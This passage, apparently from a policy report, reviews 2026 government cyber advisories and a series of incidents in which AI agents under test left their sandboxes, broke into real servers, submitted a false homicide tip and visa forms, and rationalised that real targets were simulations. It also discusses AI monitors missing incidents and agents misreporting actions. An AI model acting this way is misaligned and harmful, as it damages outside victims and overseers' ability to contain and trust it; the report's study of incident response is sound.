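State employers went further than the public alerts. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report any existing copies to their superiors for checking and possible removal. Some employees were not allowed to install it even on personal phones that used their employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

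The legal form of these notices is uncertain because the public learned of them only through leaks. Journalists have called them both warnings and a ban, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* uses both descriptions. The difference matters little to a bank clerk, who has to obey an employer's rule whatever its origin. Private companies and people at home received only advice.

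Meanwhile, other parts of the Chinese state were subsidizing the use of OpenClaw. Liao and Chen reported that a high-tech zone in Hefei offered projects up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in vouchers for computing power, and that Shenzhen's Longgang district offered subsidies of up to 4 million yuan for demonstration projects. Wuxi and Changshu also announced support. On the day the industry ministry's database published its recommendations, the National Supercomputing Internet platform announced 10 million free tokens (the units of text that AI models process) for each OpenClaw user. Tencent had launched a set of OpenClaw products the day before.

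These policies are compatible if the government wanted to keep OpenClaw out of banks and government offices but wanted other people to keep using it, more safely. In that case, the right test of the public alerts is whether users fixed their settings, not whether use fell. But the subsidies and free tokens gave people a reason to install the agent quickly, which can't have helped officials who wanted them to check it first.

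### OpenClaw after the alerts

Use of OpenClaw kept growing at first. On 14 March, four days after CNCERT's alert, *'Raise a lobster'* (Gordon, 2026) still described it as the latest craze in China's AI sector. In mid-March the security company SecurityScorecard counted about 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Six weeks earlier, Censys had seen more in the United States than in China. China had probably overtaken the United States, but the companies counted in different ways, so their totals can't show how fast use grew. Later that spring, organisers held simultaneous OpenClaw events in three Chinese cities, according to ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026).

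The public security ministry's centre warned on 13 March that the number of exposed copies was also growing rapidly (Zhao, 2026). The industry ministry had already asked organisations to look for such copies in its February alert, five weeks earlier.

The alerts could still have helped some users. Suppose China had 10,000 copies of OpenClaw in February, with 40% (4,000) exposed, and 40,000 copies in March, with 20% (8,000) exposed. Users would have become much more careful even though the number of exposed copies doubled. Judging the alerts therefore requires the share of copies exposed, measured the same way before and after, and nobody seems to have published that for China. Repeating Censys's January scan wouldn't be enough, because it searched for page titles containing OpenClaw's earlier names and might miss newer copies.

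It is also unclear whether the alerts led anyone to change the default settings. Officials had called those settings the main weakness, but at first they mostly asked users to compensate for them. Steinberger's project could have changed the defaults for new installations everywhere. Tencent, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which offered one-click installation of OpenClaw, could have given their own customers safer settings. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that the guidelines of 22 March, 12 days after CNCERT's alert, did include recommendations for cloud providers and developers.

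The workplace bans probably had more effect on the people they covered, since an employer can search its own computers and remove a program. But the change may have been small even at workplaces. Bankers told Liao and Chen that their internal networks already strictly limited access to tools like OpenClaw. Some brokerages, though, were trying it out for research and reports. There are no public figures on how many copies employers found or removed.

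Another country would be an imperfect comparison because the warning spread across borders. By 16 March, Thailand's cybersecurity agency had passed it on to Thai users in ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026).

### Advisories about a model that few people could use

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from public release because of its hacking ability, and gave access only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Several governments then warned organisations to prepare. California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, titled its bulletin *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), although hardly any of its readers could have been using the model.

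Governments warned that attackers might soon acquire hacking capabilities from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or another model. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 15 April, said that such models could reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build attacks from months to hours. The agency had seen no sign of misuse so far. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), published the next day, likewise saw "no immediate threat" but told organisations to expect more frequent disclosures of new flaws.

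Singapore asked organisations to take six immediate steps:

- repair all critical and high-severity flaws on systems exposed to the internet
- require a second proof of identity, besides a password, on administrators' accounts and gateways
- lock down test and development systems or take them offline
- tighten the settings of cloud services
- remove access that people and programs don't need
- switch on protection against floods of malicious traffic

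Any competent security team would have known this list for years. The agency's longer-term advice was a little newer, since it recommended using AI tools to look for flaws and unusual activity. The agency also wanted organisations to treat fixing serious flaws as an emergency rather than routine maintenance.

The Isle of Man advisory's first request, to repair all serious flaws, conflicts with the reasoning behind CISA's catalogue, which is that attackers use very few flaws and defenders should repair those first. Repairing all serious flaws makes more sense if AI lets attackers exploit many more of them. But organisations were already falling behind on CISA's much shorter list in 2025, and under the Isle of Man's forecast they would soon have more to repair. An advisory that asks for everything at once gives overloaded teams little help in deciding what to do first.

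India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued its own advisory on 26 April and rated it "high severity", according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). *Frontier AI Risk Defence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Khaitan & Co, describes the separate advice for large organisations, small businesses and individuals. CERT-In asked large organisations to prepare for several attacks at once, monitor their systems in real time and name in advance the technical, legal and regulatory contacts for an incident. It asked small businesses to install updates promptly and report anything suspicious, and individuals to use strong authentication and beware of AI-written scams. The request to plan for simultaneous attacks was the most useful addition, because many companies plan for a single incident that unfolds over days.

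Anthropic's restriction kept the model from most attackers, but also from most of the defenders who received these warnings. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence research institute MP-IDSA, criticises this unequal access. It concludes that India needs to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure, which is sound advice but can take years to carry out.

### Guidance for organisations that use agents

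On 1 May CISA (2026) and five other agencies, from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published guidance on a different danger, the possible actions of an organisation's own AI agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They wanted a person to approve any action that would be costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are.

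Much of the technical advice was again familiar, such as limiting access, keeping logs and replacing long-lived passwords with temporary ones. The agencies said that AI security belongs within ordinary cybersecurity. They added a warning that an agent could cause harm without any attacker. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as long as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarts. An agent might also behave differently during a test or misreport what it had done. The agencies therefore recommended comparing an agent's stated intentions with its actions and regularly testing whether it could get around its safeguards. They admitted that existing tests were immature and might miss serious problems.

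The agencies' request that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks is unusually firm. It resembles the clear "no" that had the largest effect on Korean doctors, although the agencies let each organisation judge which tasks were low-risk. The request also implied withdrawing agents from some existing work, since the agencies noted that agents already supported "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. No published figures show whether any organisation did so.

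The guidance made a quick official response possible. On 10 August ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system, reserving classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The next day the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice linking the case to the behaviour it had described in May. It advised people to review and approve what their agents do, especially when other people or businesses are involved. It also said companies with online services should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses quickly.

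This notice came closer than the others to an official bulletin about an AI system's behaviour. But the agency did not name the assistant or its developer, so readers couldn't tell whether they were using the same product. It also did not ask the developer to change anything. The agency could publish in a day because it was mostly repeating existing advice, much as India's aviation regulator had done over the fuel switches.

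### India's 12-hour patching target

On 25 May CERT-In gave organisations specific times for repairing flaws, in CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026):

| Flaw | Time to act |
| --- | --- |
| Already exploited by attackers, on internet-facing and most valuable systems | 12 hours "where feasible" |
| Critical and exposed to the internet | 1 day |
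| Already exploited by attackers, on internal systems | 1 day, unless the organisation has documented other protections |
| Critical, on valuable internal systems | 3 days |
| High-severity | 5 days, depending on risk |

Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* uses "deadline" in its headline but explains that CERT-In did not make its patching times binding. CERT-In calls the times "indicative" and says that organisations "are encouraged to implement the recommendations" according to their risks. The blueprint does repeat one obligation, from directions CERT-In issued in 2022, to report cyber incidents to the agency within six hours.

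India's Information Technology Act empowers CERT-In to issue directions as well as advisories, according to the Indian law firm JSA (2026). CERT-In may have chosen the weaker instrument because it recognised that few organisations could meet a twelve-hour target. CISA's Directive 26-04 allows US agencies three days for the most urgent flaws, and those agencies had often missed even the one-week deadlines under CISA's earlier directive. However, CERT-In's target is less extreme than it sounds, because an organisation can meet it by disconnecting the system or reducing the danger in some other way and installing the patch later.

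Indian companies may still treat the blueprint as more than a suggestion. The law firm Khaitan & Co argued in May, before the blueprint appeared, that high-severity advisories were becoming compliance benchmarks in practice. In enforcement matters, CERT-In had previously asked companies to show that they had followed relevant advisories. Draft rules for online platforms would also require attention to official advisories. Law firms benefit from telling clients that they need legal help, but the argument fits Parrillo's findings about companies that deal repeatedly with the same regulator. A company that left a known flaw open for six weeks and then suffered a break-in would have to explain why it ignored a 12-hour target.

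### From "months" to attacks under way

On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the five countries behind the May guidance, issued a joint statement to business leaders. They expected AI to transform hacking and defence within months. They asked organisations to reduce unnecessary exposure to the internet, patch faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten access and rehearse their response to an attack. They said these actions "are not new, but are now urgent".

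The advice was old, so the most important part of the statement was probably its audience. A security team may already know it should replace an old server but lack the money or authority to do it. The agencies addressed boards and executives, and urged them to give their security chiefs that money and authority.

By the autumn, attackers were using AI agents on a large scale. In its alert of 30 November, CISA named five AI attack toolkits and reported that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected. Canadian officials had dealt with cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to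 its cloud systems in under three hours. Meeting India's 12-hour target could be too slow to stop such an attack.

CISA's alert came weeks after the FBI, Microsoft and other technology companies began warning about some of the toolkits, Greig reported. The alert was useful mainly as confirmation that the attacks were widespread and had reached the government.

Although CISA now knew which tools attackers were using, its advice differed little from Singapore's in April. CISA said the toolkits changed the speed and scale of attacks, but not the methods or the flaws targeted. Singapore had already recommended all five of its measures for reducing exposure: limiting internet-facing systems, patching promptly, using stronger authentication, restricting access and dividing up networks. CISA's newer advice, which concerned speed, was to watch for sudden bursts of automated activity and to decide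 in advance who could shut down a system during an attack, so that nobody would have to wait for permission. It did not ask anything of the toolkits' makers or the companies whose models power them.

Repeating basic advice can be reasonable. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to launch a widespread campaign in February 2026. The attacker got into several devices with passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because the devices had weak passwords and no second identity check. Standard precautions would probably have stopped this. But the owners had presumably had years to hear about them, and Li and colleagues found that many people who know about a problem don't try to fix it. Another reminder adds little for such people unless it comes with a budget or a deadline.

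### The missing measurements

No public study has measured how defenders responded to any of these advisories. The nearest thing to evidence from Singapore is a statement by the Association of Banks in Singapore, 12 days after the advisory there, that local banks had improved their monitoring and their ability to respond to incidents. The association was answering questions from a news agency, according to Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026), and gave no figures. The banks had also read the news about Mythos, and may have been responding to that rather than to the advisory.

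On 5 May, members of Singapore's parliament questioned the government about Mythos, according to *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026). The financial regulator had met the heads of major banks, and the cybersecurity agency wrote to the owners of critical infrastructure, urging them to commission a review by their boards. These owners must also obtain a security certificate by the end of 2027, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*. The government was already moving towards that requirement in March, before the April advisory, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026) shows.

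Baker McKenzie, a law firm, also advised organisations to consider comparing their defences with the advisory and documenting the steps they took. Some probably did, since a written record could help them in a later dispute with a regulator or customer. But organisations can produce such records without repairing their servers, just as papers for the DC-10's cargo door were signed off although required work had not been done.

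The number of breaches is a poor measure of how well the alerts worked. Incident-response firms told Reuters in late November that they saw 30% to 100% more breaches in the previous month than a year earlier. Attackers had better tools by then, so breaches could have risen even if many organisations had followed the advice, and the increase might have been larger without it.

India's blueprint offers the best chance to test whether a repair target makes organisations fix flaws faster. News about Mythos reached every country, but the 12-hour target applied only to India, and outsiders can often detect the kind of flaw it covered by scanning. Researchers could measure how quickly Indian organisations repaired newly exploited flaws before and after 25 May, then subtract the change in countries that set no such target. The comparison would be less clear if multinational companies applied India's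 repair times everywhere, and measuring very short repair times would require scans several times a day. Companies such as Bitsight and Qualys already collect similar data, but none has published this comparison.

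## AI agents that left their test environments, July to October 2026

In the spring of 2026 governments warned organisations that attackers might use AI models to break into their systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its own models had broken into the live servers of Hugging Face, the site where many people download open-weight models, without any attacker ordering it. The models were being tested in an isolated environment and got out through a previously unknown software flaw. By October Anthropic, Google and Meta had also said that agents under test had entered real outside systems.

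On 9 October a White House task force told AI companies that reporting such incidents was "not optional". A week later three US agencies published a voluntary advisory on preventing and handling them. The companies had already announced their main changes.

### How the tests went wrong

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, which helps them decide what safeguards it needs. The model typically has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. Developers usually switch off the public version's filters to measure the model's full ability, so it is important that the test network has no route to the internet.

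After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have got online. In six runs, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to the company's report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, its code ran on 15 outside computers.

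The three Claude models involved behaved differently when they came across signs that a target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An internal research model stopped, but only after breaking in. Anthropic thought this might mean that newer models behave better, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases couldn't establish that. When it later replayed the scenarios, its newer models took severely harmful actions about 31% to 33% of the time, down from 82%, according to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*. That is a large improvement, but models that cause serious harm in about a third of such tests still need secure containment.

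Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident because the AI agent going through the records overlooked a batch of runs that had internet access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no other case of similar severity.

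Nobody knows how many such escapes there were. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that many of the companies' own researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands over the summer. The escapes did not all have the same cause, and repairing faulty test networks would not have prevented all of them. According to WDEZ, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave the model internet access.

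### Which of these models the public could use

Most of these events happened in tests rather than in customer use, but at least two of the models were also on public sale. CPO Magazine notes that Opus 4.7 had been available since mid-April. Haiku 4.5, which sent a false tip to the police in July, had been on sale since 2025.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins it reported in July. The company is judging its own product, but the claim is plausible because those safeguards include filters meant to catch hacking. If the claim is true, owners of internet-connected computers had more reason to worry about Anthropic's tests than about its customers' use of its models.

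A filter against hacking would probably have let the false tip through, because filling in a web form isn't hacking. Anthropic thinks clearer test instructions might have prevented some of the later incidents. It also acknowledges that people give models ambiguous tasks every day in ordinary use, according to PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum that summarised the company's report. A business that lets an agent browse the web could therefore have the same problem.

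### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a form there, falsely claiming to recall someone near the scene who matched "the description". According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

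| Interval | Dates | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False tip to its discovery by Anthropic | 18 July to 28 September | 72 |
| Discovery to notification of the police | 28 September to 7 October | 9 |
| Notification to Anthropic's public report | 7 to 9 October | 2 |
| Public report to the US advisory | 9 to 16 October | 7 |

The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic did not know about the incident for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police heard about it, so a strict duty to report on discovery could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Better monitoring of the tests could have prevented the other 72 days of delay.

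The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and the police never forwarded it to homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it went to spam. A more specific tip might have reached a detective and cast suspicion on a real person. The police could not tell that the sender was an AI model and learned this only because Anthropic told them. Police officials later met the company's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

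### Twenty visa applications

Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

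Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The next day it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described the false tip and several other cases, some on federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and said they had "minimal real-world impact". It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

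Anthropic found the first break-ins in July and spent August tightening its hacking tests. That same month, a model in an office-work test was filing visa applications with the State Department. The company had reacted quickly, but it had apparently tightened only the kind of test that had already gone wrong.

OpenAI and Google took longer than Anthropic to disclose incidents involving their models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google waited nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the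 Wall Street Journal asked for comment. Anthropic notified the organisations in its July report three days after identifying the break-ins, although it had yet to reach one of them when it published the report.

### The advisory of 16 October

Three US bodies wrote the advisory: a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; a centre at the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

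| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do |
| | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for anything unexpected |
| | 4. Check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence |
| | 6. Contain and stop unwanted behaviour |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve containment before restarting agents |
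| Report | 8. Work with those affected |
| | 9. Tell the government |
| | 10. Inform the public |

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that the agencies were especially concerned with unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The agencies said the practices might also apply to deployers, but did not address the public.

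The agencies advised developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, tell it clearly what is out of bounds, and be able to cut it off quickly. Where possible, developers should also let the agent connect only to an approved list of addresses through a monitored gateway. The agencies told developers to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", as agents had done that summer.

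The agencies also recommended rehearsing for incidents, giving outsiders a way to report them, and working with independent auditors. According to Johnson, senior executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Hoefer lists further steps, such as keeping logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstructing what the agent did, and finding the root cause.

### Source and target

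Under the agencies' definition, a control incident involves an agent breaking explicit or implicit limits through actions that are "significant" and "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want companies to track near misses.

In an ordinary cyber incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. Earlier slides from NIST made a similar distinction between AI as the "object" of an attack and AI as the "subject" that causes harm by misuse or malfunction. One event can involve both kinds of incident. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers, the agents were the source of a control incident and the servers were the target of a cyber incident. The visa applications involved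 no breach of the State Department's systems, but they were still a control incident on a natural reading of the definition.

Warnings about software flaws and warnings about control incidents are useful to different people. CISA sends alerts about software flaws to the owners of potential targets, because they can install the patch. The State Department had nothing to patch, and only Anthropic could stop its model from submitting forms. Advice on preventing control incidents therefore has to reach whoever is running the agent.

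If an agent obeys a command that a stranger hid in a web page, the event is not primarily a control incident under the definition, because an attacker directed the action. This is true even if the damage is identical. The exclusion makes sense for researchers who want to know how often agents cross limits unprompted. It is harder for a company to apply in the first hours after discovery, when it may not know whether anyone directed the agent.

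The false tip is also difficult to classify. Anthropic had never explicitly forbidden form submissions, so the classification depends on how "implicit" is interpreted and on whether a tip in a spam folder is "significant". The agencies asked each organisation to develop its own severity scores and left a common scale for later work.

Near misses are harder still to count. Only six of the 141,006 Anthropic runs searched led to the July incidents. An unknown number of the others had an open connection that Claude never misused. A company could reasonably count each of those runs as a near miss, or count the single faulty setting as one near miss. Unless companies count the same way, officials could mistake a careful company for a dangerous one, just as counts of confirmed user reports made Character.AI look worse than companion apps with hardly any safety staff.

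### What would make reporting compulsory

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, issued its statement on the day Anthropic published its report. It said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that it would not tolerate delay. Axios published the full text. Curi and colleagues noted that the task force had not explained how it would enforce the demand or what penalties companies might face. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the statement a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

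The task force cited no statute to give its demand force. CISA's 2021 directive on software flaws carried no penalty, but it was binding on federal agencies because a statute backed it. The task force also didn't define an incident, so a company could read the demand as covering every odd action by every model or only serious break-ins. The statement didn't name an office to receive the reports.

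The task force mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, a White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia had signed on 29 September. It committed them to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that a court couldn't enforce it. Other companies had not signed anything, although the task force addressed its demand to all of them as well.

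Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report these escapes, and no escape that clearly met the thresholds in state laws. Judged by its legal consequences, the statement of 9 October was therefore an advisory, although it was worded like an order. Peloton, by contrast, paid its penalty for late reporting under a federal law.

Companies might still obey. The task force's leaders include a Pentagon undersecretary and the chairman of the FTC, which can sue companies under existing consumer-protection law. Parrillo found that firms feel the most pressure to follow optional guidance when they deal repeatedly with the same officials, as the big AI developers now do. But Brito's objection to unenforceable threats also applies. A company that discovers an embarrassing incident nobody else has noticed has to weigh the certainty of bad publicity now against an unspecified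 consequence later.

Anthropic's conduct can't show whether the demand works, because Anthropic had told the police, the State Department and the White House before the task force issued the statement. Better evidence would be a report from a company that would otherwise have stayed silent. Officials would struggle to tell whether this had happened, since a lack of reports could mean either that agents are behaving well or that nobody is checking, as with the fuel switches after 2018.

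### The promised reporting process

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. According to a White House account, the members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

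In mid-November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months to encourage companies to report serious incidents voluntarily, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Michael was still working with companies on common reporting procedures. Emergent is a software vendor and its article is unclear about the date of the meeting, so the details need some caution. If the article is right, the task force went in about five weeks from calling reports compulsory to offering companies an incentive to make them.

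The offer responds to a real problem. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. But the task force's recommendation is only advice to the agencies, and it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or cases by state attorneys general. OpenAI already faces a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and its lawyers would have good reason to worry about a candid report even if every federal agency followed the recommendation.

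As of 30 November, companies still decided for themselves how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta. A legal duty to report would help but not guarantee reports, as the FDA found when it inspected hospitals after the morcellator cases.

### What the companies changed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all its hacking tests |
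| Late July and August | Anthropic | Kept outside hacking tests of unreleased models on hold for "several weeks"; resumed internal ones sooner |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Let METR, an independent testing organisation, investigate the Hugging Face case |
| By 1 September | Anthropic | Paused some training and moved teams to security work until they met set criteria |
| By 1 September | OpenAI and Anthropic | Slowed some releases and gave some models to selected partners first |
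| By 9 September | Anthropic | Widened its search to about 481 million records |
| 29 September | Six companies | Signed the White House accord |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Announced that it was switching off live internet access in all internal evaluations |

All the changes in the table came before the 16 October advisory, so it can't have caused any of them. Anthropic's last step was the broadest. PyTorchKR reports that the company would keep internet access off until it had confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development altogether.

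The first change has an unusually clear cause. Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it started within two days. The disclosure served the same purpose as an official alert and prompted action faster than most of the government warnings to doctors, airlines or server owners. Anthropic had strong reasons to act, since it ran similar tests, could search its own records and presumably did not want someone else to find a break-in first. It then urged other developers to carry out their own reviews. A government body could have issued the first warning only if OpenAI had told it about the escape.

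By autumn, public anger and the prospect of new laws were adding to the pressure. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* mentions calls for a federal investigation and an AI "kill switch" after the Hugging Face break-in. This added pressure could explain the accord and some of the later changes, but OpenAI's disclosure is a much better explanation for the review that began on 23 July.

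Much of the advisory resembles what the companies had already learned. In July Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet, watching tests as they ran and telling the model which systems were in scope might have prevented its incidents. The October practices include all three. The advisory may therefore mainly affect organisations that have not had a public incident, such as smaller developers and the contractors who build test networks. A court could also treat the practices as a standard of reasonable care, as the FTC treated the alert that Equifax received. Nobody has published figures on how many organisations have adopted the practices.

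### Objections to the official response

On 3 December Ariel Parnes argued in TechRadar that the advisory leaves victims "dangerously exposed" (Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*). The agencies did ask developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, which partly answers this criticism. But people can't report an incident they don't know about. The two victims that Anthropic could reach in July had not detected the intrusions, and the Philadelphia police had not recognised the tip. Victims depend on the developer to find the incident, work out whom it affected and tell them, and the advisory leaves that voluntary. Advice for affected organisations could at least cover how to recognise an agent's activity and whom to call about it.

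*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) objects to concentrating on the most advanced models. It was written in response to New York's new rules, before the federal advisory appeared, but the criticism applies to the advisory too. By early 2026 people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and in June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models running on local computers could power a self-spreading program that adapts as it goes. Someone running such a model at home is unlikely to keep tamper-proof logs or notify NIST. The agencies say the practices may apply to deployers, but that does not solve the problem. Still, most of the summer's known break-ins came from a few large developers, so it was sensible to start with them.

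Critics also complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a small group of non-profit and private research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, to test their models and investigate incidents. Johnson reports that they ask why the companies don't use established security firms. The agencies' recommendation to use independent auditors supports outside scrutiny but doesn't settle who should provide it. METR may understand AI agents better than a conventional security firm does, but know less about investigating a break-in.

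METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people can't read that much material. Anthropic had 481 million records to search and little choice but to use AI. But its first AI search missed the records containing the January break-in, and the company found them only while assembling material for METR. The agencies' fourth practice, checking the monitors, addresses this weakness. A developer could start by planting fake incidents in its records and counting how many the monitor finds.

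## What an official bulletin about an AI model would need

An agency must learn of a fault before it can warn anyone about it. The public learned of the agent escapes of 2026 from researchers, government testers, the agents' developers, and companies the agents had broken into. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but these didn't guarantee that officials would hear about such cases.

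### What developers must already report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.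 An auditor might find an incident that the company had missed and therefore not reported.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The threshold for reporting matters more than the deadline. Under SB 53, developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to get around controls even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

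Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, and developers don't have to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

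Shorter deadlines would have helped only a little with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published its brief on 18 September 2026. It recommends that policymakers:

- require developers to report near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
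- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to their source
- specify which data developers must preserve
- encourage early, candid reports by piloting "safe harbours", which give companies some legal protection
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons

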